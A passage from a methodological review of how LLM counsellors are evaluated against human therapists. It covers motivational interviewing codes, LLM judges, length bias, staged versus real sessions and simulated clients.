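Plain GPT-4o has a higher MI-consistent share than the good human counsellors but a lower partnership score than the bad ones. Both results come from the same conversations, so a researcher could report that GPT-4o is better than good counsellors or worse than bad ones, depending on the measure.

Nearly all the agents do worst on the ratio of reflections to questions. Yang and colleagues read the conversations and found that almost every reply contained a question to keep the session going. Three of the team, two of them experienced in counselling, also rated sessions for five client profiles by hand. They scored the good human counsellors above CAMI for partnership (4.26 against 3.90) and for how realistic the counsellor seemed (4.68 against 3.60). They complained that CAMI asked too many questions and kept reflecting on what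 clients liked about their bad habits.

LLM counsellors were still asking too many questions a year later. In tests for *MIThinker* (Yang, Achananuparp and colleagues, 2026), GPT-4o alone made 0.28 reflections per question, compared with 1.28 for good human counsellors. Its ratio rose to 1.17 when a smaller model, trained to write down what a counsellor might be thinking, gave it those thoughts to read before replying.

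In *AI-Augmented LLMs Achieve Therapist-Level Responses in Motivational Interviewing*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2025; not the TherapyGym team) compared 632 replies by human therapists with GPT-4's on what they call user-perceived quality. It was high for 52.7% of the human replies and 38.5% of GPT-4's. With more detailed instructions, GPT-4's figure rose to 46.8%, slightly below the therapists'.

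The study's quality labels come from AnnoMI, which based them on the videos' titles and descriptions, not on users' ratings. A classifier was trained to predict these labels from the therapist's language. There were too few low-quality sessions to train it on, so the team had GPT-4 write more, which increased the collection from 133 dialogues to 598. This makes the human figure of 52.7% hard to interpret, because we would expect about half from any collection balanced between good and bad sessions, however good therapists are in general.

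The classifier also relies on some odd clues. As MI theory would suggest, unwanted advice counts most against a reply and complex reflections count in its favour, but apostrophes, commas and the word "the" also count against it. The improved instructions warn GPT-4 about overusing apostrophes, so some of the gain may reflect punctuation rather than better counselling. Even before the new instructions, GPT-4 gave less unwanted advice than the human therapists, which is nearly the opposite of what BOLT found about solutions.

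### Why the verdicts differ from BOLT's

Both studies used the High-Low corpus, so the reference sessions can't explain why MIBot did so much better than BOLT's models. Part of the explanation is that the same sentence can get a different code under each scheme. The table compares BOLT's codes with those in MIBot's version of MISC.

| What the counsellor does | In BOLT | In MIBot's version of MISC |
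|---|---|---|
| Sympathises or reassures | Normalising: undesirable if frequent | Support: MI-consistent |
| Praises a strength | Reflection on strengths: desirable if frequent | Affirmation: MI-consistent |
| Suggests something after asking permission | Problem-solving: undesirable if frequent | MI-consistent |
| Suggests something without asking | Problem-solving: undesirable if frequent | MI-inconsistent |
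| Explains something | Psychoeducation: undesirable if frequent | Giving information: neither |

If a counsellor tells a client "it's understandable that you'd want a cigarette after a day like that", BOLT counts it towards an undesirable result and MISC counts it towards a good one. Neither is obviously wrong. MISC's rule is based on reasoning about what sympathy does for a client, whereas BOLT's is based on the finding that counsellors in the bad videos reassured clients more often. MISC has the better reason, but its rule, like BOLT's, has no limit, so a counsellor who did nothing but sympathise would score 100%.

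Permission matters even more. A rough calculation shows how much it could change the result for BOLT's GPT-4. Reflections, questions and normalising make up about 61.5% of its codes, and problem-solving and planning about 33.6%. Psychoeducation drops out, since MISC treats information as neutral. If GPT-4 never asked permission before a suggestion or a plan, its MI-consistent share would be

61.5 / (61.5 + 33.6) ≈ 65%.

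If GPT-4 always asked permission, the share would be 100%. BOLT's codes don't record permission, so we can't place GPT-4 within this range. Converting BOLT codes to MISC codes is also inexact, because BOLT codes whole turns while MISC codes single utterances, and working out a plan together is not quite the same as giving advice. Even a GPT-4 that never asked would probably look better under MISC than under BOLT, but it would still fall well short of the good human sessions, so the codes alone don't explain MIBot's 98%.

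The models' instructions probably explain much of the rest. BOLT's are a few lines in the style of a Reddit post, and Chiu and colleagues found that adding one sentence nearly halved GPT-4's problem-solving. MIBot's instructions forbid the behaviours that count against a counsellor in MISC. Jha and colleagues went further, with a long prompt that explains the principles of MI, defines simple and complex reflections, and tells the model not to end every reply with a question. They tried increasingly detailed versions to get the best adherence. This is a sensible way to build a counsellor, but it means the models were in effect told how they would be scored.

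MIBot made 1.3 reflections per question, while the plain GPT-4o in the CAMI tests made 0.18, about a seventh as many. Both tests used the same version of GPT-4o, so the model can't explain the gap. The instructions may not explain all of it either, because the coders and clients also differed.

Newer models may also be better counsellors, but the evidence is thin. None of these studies gave the 2023 version of GPT-4 and a newer model the same instructions and coded both in the same way. The closest comparison is between GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 in the CAMI tests. With plain instructions, GPT-4o's MI-consistent share was 30 percentage points higher, but with CAMI's step-by-step procedure the difference was only 6 points. The choice of model seems to matter most to people who write poor instructions, including most people who use a general chatbot as a therapist.

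LLMs don't always score high on MITI. Jha and colleagues cite a study by Oster and colleagues in which GPT-4o, with simple instructions, held 45-minute conversations with human actors and scored only 2.5 for technique and 2.7 for relationship, both below "fair". They also cite a study by Hu and colleagues that used nearly the same method as theirs on three Chinese models. The overall ratings were similar, at about 4, but only 24–31% of the reflections were complex, compared with 96–99% in Bengaluru. A gap that large suggests that the two teams prompted their models very differently or distinguished simple from complex reflections differently.

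### Does a score above the experts' show more skill?

At least 96% of the NIMHANS models' reflections were complex, compared with 51% for the good counsellors in AnnoMI. MITI's threshold for good practice is 50%. If more complex reflections always mean better counselling, the models are far better than these counsellors. If the benefit levels off somewhere above 50%, the models score higher only because the scale has no upper limit for good practice.

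There is a good case that the models' higher ratings partly reflect skill. In a live MI session, the counsellor has to listen, think of a reflection, phrase it, and resist the urge to give advice, all within a second or two. A model doesn't get tired or impatient. When the psychiatrist could take as long as she liked, her turns scored about as well as the best models', and two other psychiatrists couldn't reliably tell hers from theirs. They labelled 51% of her transcripts as AI-written, compared with 57% of Gemini's and 60% of Gemma's. This suggests that the models write what an expert would say with more time to think. Human raters also gave the models more than 4 out of 5 for technique and relationship. These ratings are overall judgements, so a model can't raise them simply by adding reflections.

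The case for LLM counsellors is strongest for behaviours that a counsellor should avoid altogether, such as scolding. MIBot's 98% means that about 2% of its coded behaviour was inconsistent with MI, compared with 8% in the good human sessions. Less of this behaviour is always better, so the lower rate is a real improvement, though a counsellor needs to do more than avoid faults.

For reflections, the more convincing explanation is the one Jha and colleagues themselves suggest, that their result may be a "measurement artefact". A "yeah" at the right moment can be more natural and more helpful than a complex reflection, but MITI gives it no code. When the psychiatrist said "Okay", her MITI counts didn't change, while the models were credited with a complex reflection each time.

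Length also raises the score. A MITI coder counts a turn's reflection as complex if any part of it is, so a counsellor who says more has more chances to be credited with one. Suppose each reflective sentence has a 39% chance of being complex, as the psychiatrist's reflections did. A turn with two such sentences would then count as complex 1 − 0.61² ≈ 63% of the time, and a turn with three 77% of the time. Gemini's median turn is 27 words, enough for about two sentences. Length could therefore explain a good part of the gap between 39% and 96%, but probably not all of it, so Gemini does seem to prefer complex reflections.

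MI is supposed to get the client talking, but MITI's summary scores don't include who talks most. Patients in the real sessions spoke about 19 words per turn. If they said as much to the models, Gemini, at 27 words per turn, would do roughly 58% of the talking, and the other two models about 70%. Yang and colleagues put the limit at 60% for a proficient counsellor and 50% for an expert. These shares are estimates from medians, and patients might have said more or less to a different therapist.

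Other researchers are already suspicious of very high scores. In the CAMI tests, a rival method made 82% of its reflections complex, which Yang and colleagues took as a possible sign of overuse. In MIThinker, Yang and colleagues argue that their counsellor's lower shares of open questions and complex reflections count in its favour because they are closer to those of good human counsellors. Yet the same table marks higher scores as better, and they present their counsellor's MI-consistent share of 94.7% as a strength, although good human counsellors' share is 82.4%. It would be more consistent to decide in advance which behaviours a counsellor can overdo.

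The Toronto group has also moved away from the summary scores that made MIBot look good. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) write in *Evaluation of Motivational Interviewing Counsellors with Task-Aware Multi-Stage LLM-Based Simulated Clients* that such scores capture "only part of the picture", because the right technique depends on the client and the moment. Good human counsellors score 92% and MIBot scores 98%, which leaves little room at the top of the scale. It can be used to identify a counsellor who lectures, but not to tell which of two good counsellors is better.

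To help settle the matter for reflections, researchers could show experienced counsellors or former clients the same moment in a session, once with the psychiatrist's "Okay" and once with Gemini's 27-word reflection, and ask which reply they would prefer. The two psychiatrists in Bengaluru judged only who had written each transcript, and they saw only the crafted set, in which the human turns were as polished as the models'.

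## Skill, timing and relationship: the parts of therapist quality that codes leave out

A 58-year-old smoker tells his counsellor, "My dad smoked until the week he died. He was 61." One counsellor might reply, "You're scared that you only have three years left," and another, "This brings up a lot of difficult feelings for you." BOLT would label both replies as reflections on emotions, and MITI would count both as complex because the client did not name a feeling. But the first counsellor has worked out what the client is probably afraid of, while the second counsellor's reply would suit almost any client.

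A count can't distinguish these counsellors, because each has made one reflection. It couldn't distinguish them after a whole session either, if one made 20 apt reflections and the other made 20 hollow ones. This is a serious weakness in the premise that the behaviours BOLT counts are the ones that matter. MISC's counts have the same weakness, though MITI's empathy score partly avoids it.

Even the apt reply could be a mistake if the client had made the remark as a joke a minute after sitting down. He might not want a stranger to tell him that he is scared.

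### Fitting the reply to the client

Responsiveness means fitting what the counsellor does to the client's state at that moment. BOLT's closest measure is adaptability, which is how often a therapist behaviour follows a particular client behaviour. Unlike a plain count of suggestions, it can show when a counsellor responds to grief with a list of suggestions.

However, the adaptability measure uses only six codes to describe the client and is based only on the preceding turn. Annoyance at a smoke-free office and grief for a brother both count as sharing a negative emotion. No code records that a client mentioned the brother ten minutes ago and has barely spoken since.

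Adaptability is also an average, so it doesn't show whether the counsellor chose the right moments. After clients share a negative emotion, GPT-4 reflects the emotion 27% of the time, the same rate as therapists in high-quality sessions. Suppose there are 100 such moments and a reflection would help at 27 of them. A counsellor who reflects at exactly those 27 scores 27%, and so does one who picks 27 at random, even though only about 7 of the random picks would help.

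The measure also does not separate how often counsellors do something in general from how much they adjust to the client. BOLT's figures for offering solutions show the difference.

| | All turns | After a negative emotion | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 57.8% | 37.1% | −36% |
| High-quality sessions | 21.2% | 12.1% | −43% |
| Low-quality sessions | 30.5% | 25.9% | −15% |

BOLT counts the 37.1% against GPT-4, but GPT-4 offers about a third fewer solutions when a client is upset. That reduction is nearly as large as the good counsellors' and more than twice as large as the bad counsellors'. GPT-4 still offers three times as many solutions as the good counsellors at these moments, which is a fault, but the cause is its high usual rate rather than a failure to respond to distress.

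### Rating skill directly

Researchers can ask someone to judge how skilful a session is instead of counting behaviours. In Huang and colleagues' TherapyGym, two clinicians and an LLM judge used the Cognitive Therapy Rating Scale to score the same simulated dialogues. The clinicians, both co-authors, did not know which model had played the therapist.

On the nine skills that the team kept, the judge's ratings had an average rank correlation of 0.56 with the clinicians' (1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship). The two clinicians' ratings on those skills correlated with each other only slightly more, at about 0.61, though that figure is rough because only 23 dialogues had ratings from both.

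The judge also scored the 133 AnnoMI conversations. The high-quality ones averaged 41% of the maximum score and the low-quality ones 13%. Given one conversation from each group, the judge would score the high-quality one higher 93% of the time. These conversations are demonstrations, although Huang and colleagues describe them as real therapy sessions. The judge can therefore tell good demonstrations from bad ones, but a program that counts reflections can also do this fairly well.

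*PSYCHEPASS* (Chen, Wan and colleagues, 2026) tests timing more directly. A simulated client follows a script for 40 to 50 turns and at set points says something that calls for a particular skill. For example, the client says they wish they could talk to their dead father, and a skilled therapist might suggest speaking to an empty chair as if he were sitting in it. An LLM judge then compares two models' sessions with the same client and picks a winner on each of 12 qualities, including empathy, handling trauma and remembering what the client said.

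Chen and colleagues contrast this design with tests such as MindEval (2025), in which a model chats freely with a simulated client and a judge scores each session separately. They argue that free chats often don't reach the difficult moments, and that separate scores are too close together to rank the models. But when sessions are compared in pairs, their order can influence the judge. In the team's first attempt, the judge chose the session in one position 57% of the time and the session in the other 38%, even though each pair appeared in both orders. Presenting the sessions in alternating stages narrowed the split to 47% and 46%.

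General-purpose models took the top six places in the tournament, with GPT-5.2 first, and models built for counselling took the bottom six. PsyLLM, one of the counselling models, still scored higher than GPT-5.2 on empathy. Chen and colleagues didn't include a human therapist because they thought short, text-only sessions would put a therapist at an unfair disadvantage and there would be too many conversations to manage. The tournament therefore doesn't show whether the best model is as skilful as a therapist.

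A good exam score doesn't prove that a model is a skilled therapist. In *Roleplaying with Structure*, Vu, Tan and colleagues (2025) trained a small Llama 3 model on simulated therapy sessions. One version's score on a multiple-choice counselling exam fell from 0.54 to 0.48, but therapists judged that this kind of training made models better at playing a therapist.

### Rating real sessions automatically

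The sessions discussed so far were simulated or staged. *Scaling Therapy Supervision* (Pillai, Roach and colleagues, 2026) used recordings of real, hour-long CBT sessions with people who had schizophrenia or other serious mental illnesses. Two supervisors rated 30 sessions between them on 60 yes-or-no items, and both rated ten of the sessions. Their agreement with each other was 0.71, while the team's chosen language model reached 0.46 agreement with them. The model's figure may be slightly too high, because the team used the same 30 sessions to choose the model and its instructions.

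The table compares this with the two previous studies. The first row shows rank correlations and the other rows show agreement beyond chance, so the figures are comparable only within a row.

| Sessions | LLM judge and clinicians | Two clinicians |
|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues: simulated CBT dialogues | 0.56 | 0.61 |
| Chen and colleagues: a strong and a weak model | 0.96–1.00 | 0.96 |
| Chen and colleagues: two strong models | 0.57–0.58 | 0.85 |
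| Pillai and colleagues: real CBT sessions | 0.46 | 0.71 |

LLM judges do well when one session is obviously better, but they do worse than clinicians when the difference is subtle or the session is real. Comparing a competent LLM counsellor with a competent therapist is more like these difficult cases.

Pillai and colleagues also applied their model to 102 sessions from a separate trial, in which one therapist gave some clients CBT and others only supportive contact. The CBT sessions scored higher on all five CBT skills, and the difference was clear for every skill except guided discovery, the one TherapyGym's clinicians agreed on least. This shows that the model can detect whether a therapist used CBT, but not that it can tell skilful CBT from clumsy CBT.

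Two training experiments give another reason to be cautious about skill scores. When Huang and colleagues trained a model using only the judge's skill scores, its average score rose from 0.16 to 0.53, but its average rate of safety failures, such as not responding to a crisis, rose from 38% to 43%. When they added a penalty for unsafe replies, the skill score reached 0.59 and the failure rate fell to 13%. Chen and colleagues trained a model on their tournament results, and it became much better at empathy but worse at handling crises and ethics.

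### Blind comparisons of replies

In *Can LLMs Address Mental Health Questions?*, Wang, Keedy and colleagues (2025) showed raters human and model replies side by side without saying which was which. They took 90 questions from a public forum where licensed therapists answer strangers, and collected answers to the same questions from ChatGPT, Gemini and Llama. The raters were 150 members of the public and 23 licensed therapists, and each rated a human and a model answer to three questions.

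Both groups preferred the models' answers on every quality, including clarity, respect and encouragement. The therapists also found them more professionally acceptable. The evidence from the therapists is weaker because there were few of them. With a strict correction for the number of tests, only three of their 18 comparisons remain statistically significant. The blinding was also imperfect, since people correctly identified both authors about half the time, compared with the 16% expected from guessing. But those who could tell the authors apart did not rate the answers differently from those who could not.

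Despite these ratings, about three-quarters of the public said they would rather get help from a human therapist. Only about a quarter of the therapists would recommend a language model even for general information, and 70% were extremely unlikely to recommend one for the kind of advice given in therapy. Professional self-interest may explain some of the therapists' reluctance, but many were worried about incorrect or harmful content, which ratings of three harmless answers would not reveal. Wang and colleagues say that answering a stranger on a forum is very different from treating a client.

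Kamber, Brogna and colleagues (2026), in *Mind Companion*, instead used transcripts of real acceptance and commitment therapy (ACT), which helps people make room for painful thoughts and act on what they value. Eleven professionals, ten of them licensed, each saw ten moments from the sessions, with a summary and up to ten preceding turns. They rated the therapist's actual reply and one by GPT-5.2 from 1 to 7, without knowing which was which. GPT-5.2 averaged 5.3 and the therapists 3.5. The gap was largest on collaboration, which the model's instructions specifically encouraged.

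These results count in the models' favour. Professionals tend to prefer what a model writes at a given moment, when they have the same text in front of them. This preference may not hold over a whole session, because a reply that reads well alone has to show understanding, warmth and partnership all at once, while a therapist can spread these over ten turns and use the eleventh to ask a short question.

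### Near-perfect scores from LLM judges

Kamber and colleagues also had an LLM judge, OpenAI's o3-mini, rate the same ten pairs of replies. It gave much higher ratings than the professionals did.

| Overall rating, out of 7 | Professionals | LLM judge | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 5.30 | 6.65 | +1.35 |
| Human therapists | 3.52 | 4.47 | +0.95 |

The judge found nothing counterproductive in any of GPT-5.2's replies and gave them a perfect 7 on this measure, whereas the professionals gave them 5.1. The judge added more to the model's scores than to the therapists', which widened the gap between them. Adding the same amount to every score would not have affected the comparison.

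Kamber and colleagues cite correlations of 0.72 to 0.86 between the judge and the professionals as evidence that the judge ranks replies reliably. But if they calculated these across all 20 replies, much of the agreement could come from both preferring GPT-5.2's replies. In that case, the correlations would not show that the judge can pick the better of two replies by GPT-5.2.

*When Can We Trust LLMs in Mental Health?* (Badawi, Rahimi and colleagues, 2025), a much larger benchmark, found a similar excess. Three experts with psychiatric training and four LLM judges rated ten replies to each of 1,000 messages, one from a human and nine from different models. On a scale from 1 to 5, the LLM judges scored the models' empathy 0.6 to 0.8 points higher than the experts did.

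The judges ranked the nine models in nearly the same order as the experts on guidance (0.85 to 0.95, where 1 is perfect), but did much worse on safety (0.26 to 0.69). One likely reason is that the experts gave almost every model close to full marks for safety, which left little difference to rank. These figures compare each model's average over 1,000 replies, so errors on individual replies largely cancel out. A judge that ranks the models well might still be poor at recognising individual replies that would hurt a client.

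The benchmark is less useful for comparing models with humans. Its main table of expert ratings covers only the nine models, and ChatGPT-4 had reworded some of the "human" replies before the study began. In the one example with full ratings, the experts gave the human reply 1 for guidance and 3 for empathy, and GPT-4o's reply 5 for guidance and 4 for empathy.

### Whether raters reward length and polish

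In the ACT study, the therapists' replies averaged 30 words and GPT-5.2's averaged 84. Kamber and colleagues warn that this difference may have biased the ratings. Length may also have biased the ratings of the forum answers, since a randomly chosen ChatGPT answer was longer than a randomly chosen therapist's answer about 98% of the time, based on the effect size that Wang and colleagues report.

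Length doesn't seem to be the whole explanation, though, because short model replies also scored well. In the ACT study, GPT-4.1-mini's replies averaged only 33 words, and the LLM judge gave them 6.2 out of 7, compared with 4.7 for the therapists' and 6.5 for GPT-5.2's. The average lengths are not fully comparable, because the therapists' replies varied far more in length, and a few long ones probably pulled up an average made mostly of very short ones. But GPT-5.2's replies were 50 words longer than GPT-4.1-mini's on average and scored only 0.3 points higher.

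Huang and colleagues tested whether padding raises scores by lengthening two or three of the therapist's turns in each of 320 sessions without adding any CBT. The judge's average score went from 0.232 to 0.227. Adding CBT jargon didn't raise it either. This is good evidence that a few longer turns don't easily inflate scores from their judge, which rates a whole session against detailed descriptions.

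Nobody has run the same test on human raters, and the evidence from the forum study is mixed. Gemini's answers were closer in length to the therapists' than the other models' answers were. Among members of the public who had never had therapy, Gemini's advantage over the therapists was smaller than ChatGPT's, as one would expect if they preferred longer answers. But the therapist raters had three statistically clear preferences, all for Gemini. Length probably accounts for some of the models' lead, but not all of it.

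Kamber and colleagues dropped every moment where the therapist's reply had fewer than 30 characters, to avoid comparing a model's paragraph with an "mm-hm". This spared the therapists some low ratings, but it also removed any moments when saying almost nothing was the best choice.

### When flexible practice counts as an error

The raters in the ACT study also judged whether each reply was consistent with ACT. Across 320 moments, the LLM judge rated the therapists' replies consistent 65% of the time and GPT-5.2's 94% of the time. On the ten moments the professionals saw, they rated the therapists' replies consistent 38% of the time and GPT-5.2's 90% of the time.

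These therapists were giving ACT in a study that found it highly effective. Either they departed from it in most of their replies, or the raters had too narrow an idea of what it looks like. Kamber and colleagues suggest that the therapists flexibly drew on other methods, while the models stuck closely to the ACT manuals in their instructions. Seven of the 11 professionals who rated the replies had basic knowledge of ACT or none, so they may have recognised textbook phrases more easily than an experienced therapist's version of the same idea. The ten moments may also have been unusual, since the LLM judge scored the therapists at only 40% on them.

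This doesn't prove that the departures were good therapy. But a therapist who sets the manual aside because the client has just started crying scores lower for consistency than a model that carries on with it. A high consistency score is therefore weak evidence of skill unless someone also checks whether following the method was right at that moment.

TherapyGym contains a more extreme case. It used one LLM judge to score both Gemini 2.0 Flash, which got 0.78 on the CBT scale, and the good counsellors in AnnoMI, who got 0.41. But those counsellors were demonstrating motivational interviewing, so the gap is very weak evidence about who is the better therapist. They scored 0.14 for homework and 0.16 for setting an agenda, which are central to CBT but not to motivational interviewing.

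The scale that Pillai and colleagues used sensibly lets a supervisor mark a step as "appropriately omitted", and that step then counts the same as one the therapist took. This gives therapists credit for holding back appropriately, which counts of behaviour don't do.

It is less clear that the language model applied this rule properly. The treatment manual reserves social skills training for weeks seven and eight. The model gave sessions in those weeks an average of 3.2 out of 6 for it, and earlier sessions 1.3. Pillai and colleagues present this match with the manual as a sign that the scores are valid. But a therapist who leaves the training out in week three is also following the manual, and arguably should not lose points for it.

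### What a transcript leaves out

A transcript doesn't record the client's tone or the therapist's. If a client says "I'm fine" after a long silence, looking at the floor, the transcript reads the same as if the client had said it cheerfully. It also omits a nod from the therapist that keeps the client talking.

This affects direct ratings of skill as well as counts. On the Cognitive Therapy Rating Scale, the top mark for understanding requires the therapist to convey it through "appropriate verbal and non-verbal responses", such as a sympathetic tone. A rater with only a transcript has to guess at the non-verbal responses. Pillai and colleagues think missing tone and pacing may partly explain why their model agreed less with the supervisors than the supervisors did with each other. But they also write that the supervisors rated transcripts. If so, the supervisors lacked the same cues, and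 their absence doesn't explain the difference in agreement.

Clinicians could measure what is lost in transcripts by rating the same sessions twice, once from the recording and once from the transcript. None of these teams had them do this, and Pillai and colleagues no longer could, because they had not kept the recordings. The size of the loss is therefore unknown, but it is probably smaller when judging whether a therapist set homework than when judging whether the therapist was kind.

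Giving the model a voice doesn't solve the problem. Mind Companion speaks through an animated character with a synthetic voice and facial expressions, but it converts the client's speech to text and judges emotion from the words alone. It therefore misses the tone in which a client says "I'm fine". It also chooses the character's gestures at random from a few prepared sequences. Random gestures from a human therapist would soon unsettle a client. The professionals rated only the written replies, so their ratings don't show whether the character's voice and gestures help or harm.

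### What a single session leaves out

The ACT sessions lasted 72 minutes on average and contained about 680 turns, while TherapyGym's simulated sessions have ten turns. Even a full session is a small part of most treatments, and some of a therapist's most important work takes place over weeks.

One example is repairing a breach in the relationship. Suppose a counsellor recommends nicotine gum and the smoker says, "You sound just like my doctor." She could defend the gum, or she could say, "I got ahead of you there. What did your doctor do?" BOLT would code the question but not the admission, because it has no code for admitting a mistake. It may not be clear whether the repair worked until the following week, when the counsellor sees whether he comes back.

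Remembering what a client has said is another part of therapist quality. Chen and colleagues test this within a single session, by having the client ask, for instance, whether the model remembers a conflict with a brother that the client mentioned earlier. Mind Companion keeps a record between sessions of up to 100 facts about the client and 100 observations about how the client thinks and copes, but its design favours objective facts. When a client says, "I don't like living in a shared apartment anymore," the stored fact is that the client lives in a shared apartment. Unless another part of the system records the complaint, the model may begin the next session with no record that the client is unhappy there, which a human therapist might remember even after forgetting the apartment.

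The working alliance also takes time to form. A questionnaire after one conversation, like the empathy ratings that smokers gave MIBot, can show whether a counsellor made a good first impression, but not whether the client will trust the counsellor with something shameful in the sixth week or whether the two will still agree on their goals. The ACT transcripts cover three sessions with each of 15 clients, enough for some study of how a relationship develops, but Kamber and colleagues used them only as a source of single moments.

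Chen and colleagues came closest to studying a longer relationship. Before the tournament, they had about 200 people talk to language models in counselling sessions over a month and comment on the replies. They used the comments to choose their 12 qualities, which include memory and variety. Variety is easy to overlook when judging a single reply. In a sample conversation from Badawi and colleagues, a 19-year-old describes mood swings and violent outbursts, and seven of the nine models begin by praising her courage or welcoming her decision to reach out. A rater who reads one of these replies may well find it warm, but a client who hears the same opening every week would probably stop believing it.

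## Staged sessions, frozen transcripts and simulated clients

Most of the human clients in BOLT's reference sessions were acting, and the language models never spoke to a human client. The fourth premise, that the simulated sessions show how models treat real clients, addresses only the models' behaviour. The human counsellors might also have behaved differently with someone who had really come for help.

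### Actors and real clients

One of the few direct comparisons comes from cattle vets, who often have to persuade farmers to change how they care for their animals. In *Clinician motivational interviewing skills in 'simulated' and 'real-life' consultations differ*, Bard, Forsberg and colleagues (2023) studied 36 Swedish vets, half of whom had attended six workshops on MI. Each vet advised an actor by phone in three role-plays. The actors had a farm profile but no script, and began undecided about changing anything. The vets also recorded visits to their own clients' farms. Professional coders who didn't know the vets' identities scored 106 role-plays and 170 farm visits with MITI.

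| Average score or count | With actors | With real clients |
|---|---|---|
| Cultivating change talk (1 to 5) | 2.63 | 1.58 |
| Partnership (1 to 5) | 3.12 | 2.05 |
| Empathy (1 to 5) | 2.95 | 2.27 |
| Seeking collaboration | 2.8 | 0.6 |
| Persuading with permission | 3.4 | 1.0 |
| Persuading without permission | 6.4 | 5.3 |
| Questions | 9.8 | 15.5 |
| Simple reflections | 2.5 | 5.6 |
| Complex reflections | 3.1 | 4.6 |

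The vets scored about a point lower on partnership and on cultivating change talk with real farmers than with actors. Yet they also reflected more with the farmers, and their average number of reflections divided by their average number of questions was 0.66, compared with 0.58 with actors. A researcher who counted only reflections and questions would conclude that the vets did slightly better with real clients, but the coders' overall ratings show that they did clearly worse. BOLT relies on counts and has no code for asking permission or seeking collaboration, so it could easily miss this kind of decline.

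Bard and colleagues suggest several reasons for the decline. People who know that a role-play is a test tend to display the skills they think the assessors want. Farm visits often cover several problems at once, with many distractions, and farmers are used to vets giving instructions. The role-plays also took place by phone rather than in person, and the vet and client were of the same sex in 81% of role-plays but only 44% of visits, so the study can't show how much of the decline came from the acting itself. However, the vets chose which clients to record and, for long visits, which 20 minutes to have scored, which should have raised their scores with real clients.

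The vets' rank order was similar in both settings, with only five of the 36 changing skill group, but this is weaker evidence than it seems because all 18 untrained vets were in the lowest group both times. The five who moved were all among the 18 trained vets. Bard and colleagues also set lower thresholds for the farm visits, because the vets' scores there were otherwise too low to spread them across the groups. Still, 13 of the trained vets landed in the same group twice, compared with about six expected if they had been sorted at random into groups of the same sizes. A vet's skill with actors is therefore a useful but far from perfect guide to their skill with farmers.

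Earlier studies of MI clinicians found a weaker link. *Correspondence of Motivational Interviewing Adherence and Competence Ratings* (Decker, Carroll and colleagues, 2012) compared clinicians' sessions with real and role-played clients. Bard and colleagues give its correlations as 0.05 to 0.27, with poor agreement about which clinicians met the required standard. They also cite a 2014 study by Imel and colleagues, where the correlation for adherence averaged about 0.4 and ranged from 0.04 to 0.75. At a correlation of 0.27, clinicians' scores with actors account for only 7% of the variation in their scores with clients, and at 0.4 they account for 16%. The correlations may be weak partly because clinicians were judged on very few sessions, and sessions with real clients can vary a lot. The vets had three role-plays and about five visits each, and half had no training, which makes it easier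 to tell the skilled from the unskilled.

The farmers had come to discuss sick calves rather than their own distress, and few of the vets became even moderately skilled at MI, so the size of the vets' decline is weak evidence of how far a therapist's scores would fall. But their results do show that the same person, with the same training and the same scoring scheme, can score quite differently when the client is real. Given this and the studies of MI clinicians, a staged session is a poor guide to how any particular counsellor treats clients.

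For BOLT, this suggests that the good sessions in the High-Low corpus, which are mostly demonstrations and role-plays, show better counselling than good counsellors usually provide at work. A model could therefore fall short of these sessions and still do as well as a good counsellor on an ordinary day. Exaggerated bad sessions bias the comparison in the model's favour, because almost any model looks restrained beside them. Since BOLT's dividing line is the midpoint between the two groups, these errors partly cancel out.

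### What happens when the client can't answer

BOLT's single-response simulation uses a frozen transcript, so the client's words stay the same whatever the model writes. The psychiatric institute in Bengaluru used the same method when it ranked Gemini above its own psychiatrist.

Suppose a smoker says he has tried to quit twice. The human counsellor asks, "What happened the second time?" and he answers, "My brother died. I bought a pack on the way home from the hospital." At the same point, a model writes, "Two attempts show real determination. Nicotine patches might make the difference this time." For its next turn, the model is given the human's question and the client's answer, but not its own remark about patches, so it can respond kindly to the death. But if the client had heard that remark, he would probably have talked about patches and might never have mentioned his brother.

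The method makes the model look better here, because a human asked the question that led to the disclosure and the model gets to respond to it. It also misses any harm the model's reply would do. If the remark about patches would have annoyed the client into giving one-word answers for the next ten minutes, the method would not show it.

A frozen transcript can also make a model look worse. Because the transcript doesn't include the model's earlier replies, as a real conversation would, the model may recommend patches several times, and BOLT would count each suggestion. GPT-4's results fit this explanation, since it seems to offer solutions more often in single replies than in full conversations. But the larger Llama 2 model does the opposite, so repetition can't fully explain the results.

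BOLT instructs the model to match the therapist's style, which may add to the problem. More than a quarter of the human therapist turns in the High-Low corpus come from low-quality sessions, so the model is sometimes told to write like a counsellor who lectures. Some of its resemblance to bad counsellors may therefore come from following this instruction. Researchers could check by comparing what a model writes in the high-quality transcripts with what it writes in the low-quality ones.

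Chiu and colleagues use single replies partly so that no simulated client can influence the model's answer. This has the advantage that the human and the model respond to the same words from the same person. The method is a fair way to find out what a model would say next at a given point in a session, but it can't show how the client would have replied.

### BOLT's simulated client

In BOLT's full conversations, GPT-4 plays a client who responds to the model, working from the transcript of a finished human session. Chiu and colleagues tell it to ignore the earlier conversation, but the transcript contains everything the original client had revealed by the end, perhaps only because a patient counsellor had drawn it out. If a brother's death came up in the fifteenth turn, the simulated client knows about it from the start and may mention it in the second, which makes the model's job easier.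 A client based on a bad session may make the job harder by starting out irritated by lectures that the model never gave.

The consistency score of 2.95 out of 3 measures coherence, not realism, so it doesn't address either problem. A client who answered every suggestion with "Thank you, I'll try that tonight" would be perfectly consistent, while a real smoker might agree to try patches and then say five minutes later that they are useless. GPT-4's consistency ratings matched human judgements about 96% of the time, but they involved no comparison with how real clients talk.

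Chiu and colleagues also read some of the simulated conversations and found that they followed the theme and structure of the original sessions. This isn't clearly a good sign, because a client who meets a very different counsellor ought to have a different conversation.

### Do simulated clients behave like people?

Tests suggest that more recent simulated clients tend to get better too quickly. *PSI-Bench* (Hoang, Mehri and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 simulated versions of depressed patients, made by combining seven language models with two methods of instructing them. Each talked to an LLM counsellor for up to 16 turns. Another language model then labelled every patient message by its stage in therapy. In the "problem" stage the patient keeps returning to the same stuck story, in "transition" they begin to examine it, and in "change" they show a new understanding or a clear emotional shift.

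Simulated patients left the problem stage at around turn 3, while over 40% of the human patients used for comparison remained in it throughout the 16 turns. The simulated patients also wrote much longer messages, and their feelings shifted from negative to positive in similar ways. The humans' feelings were more neutral and more varied.

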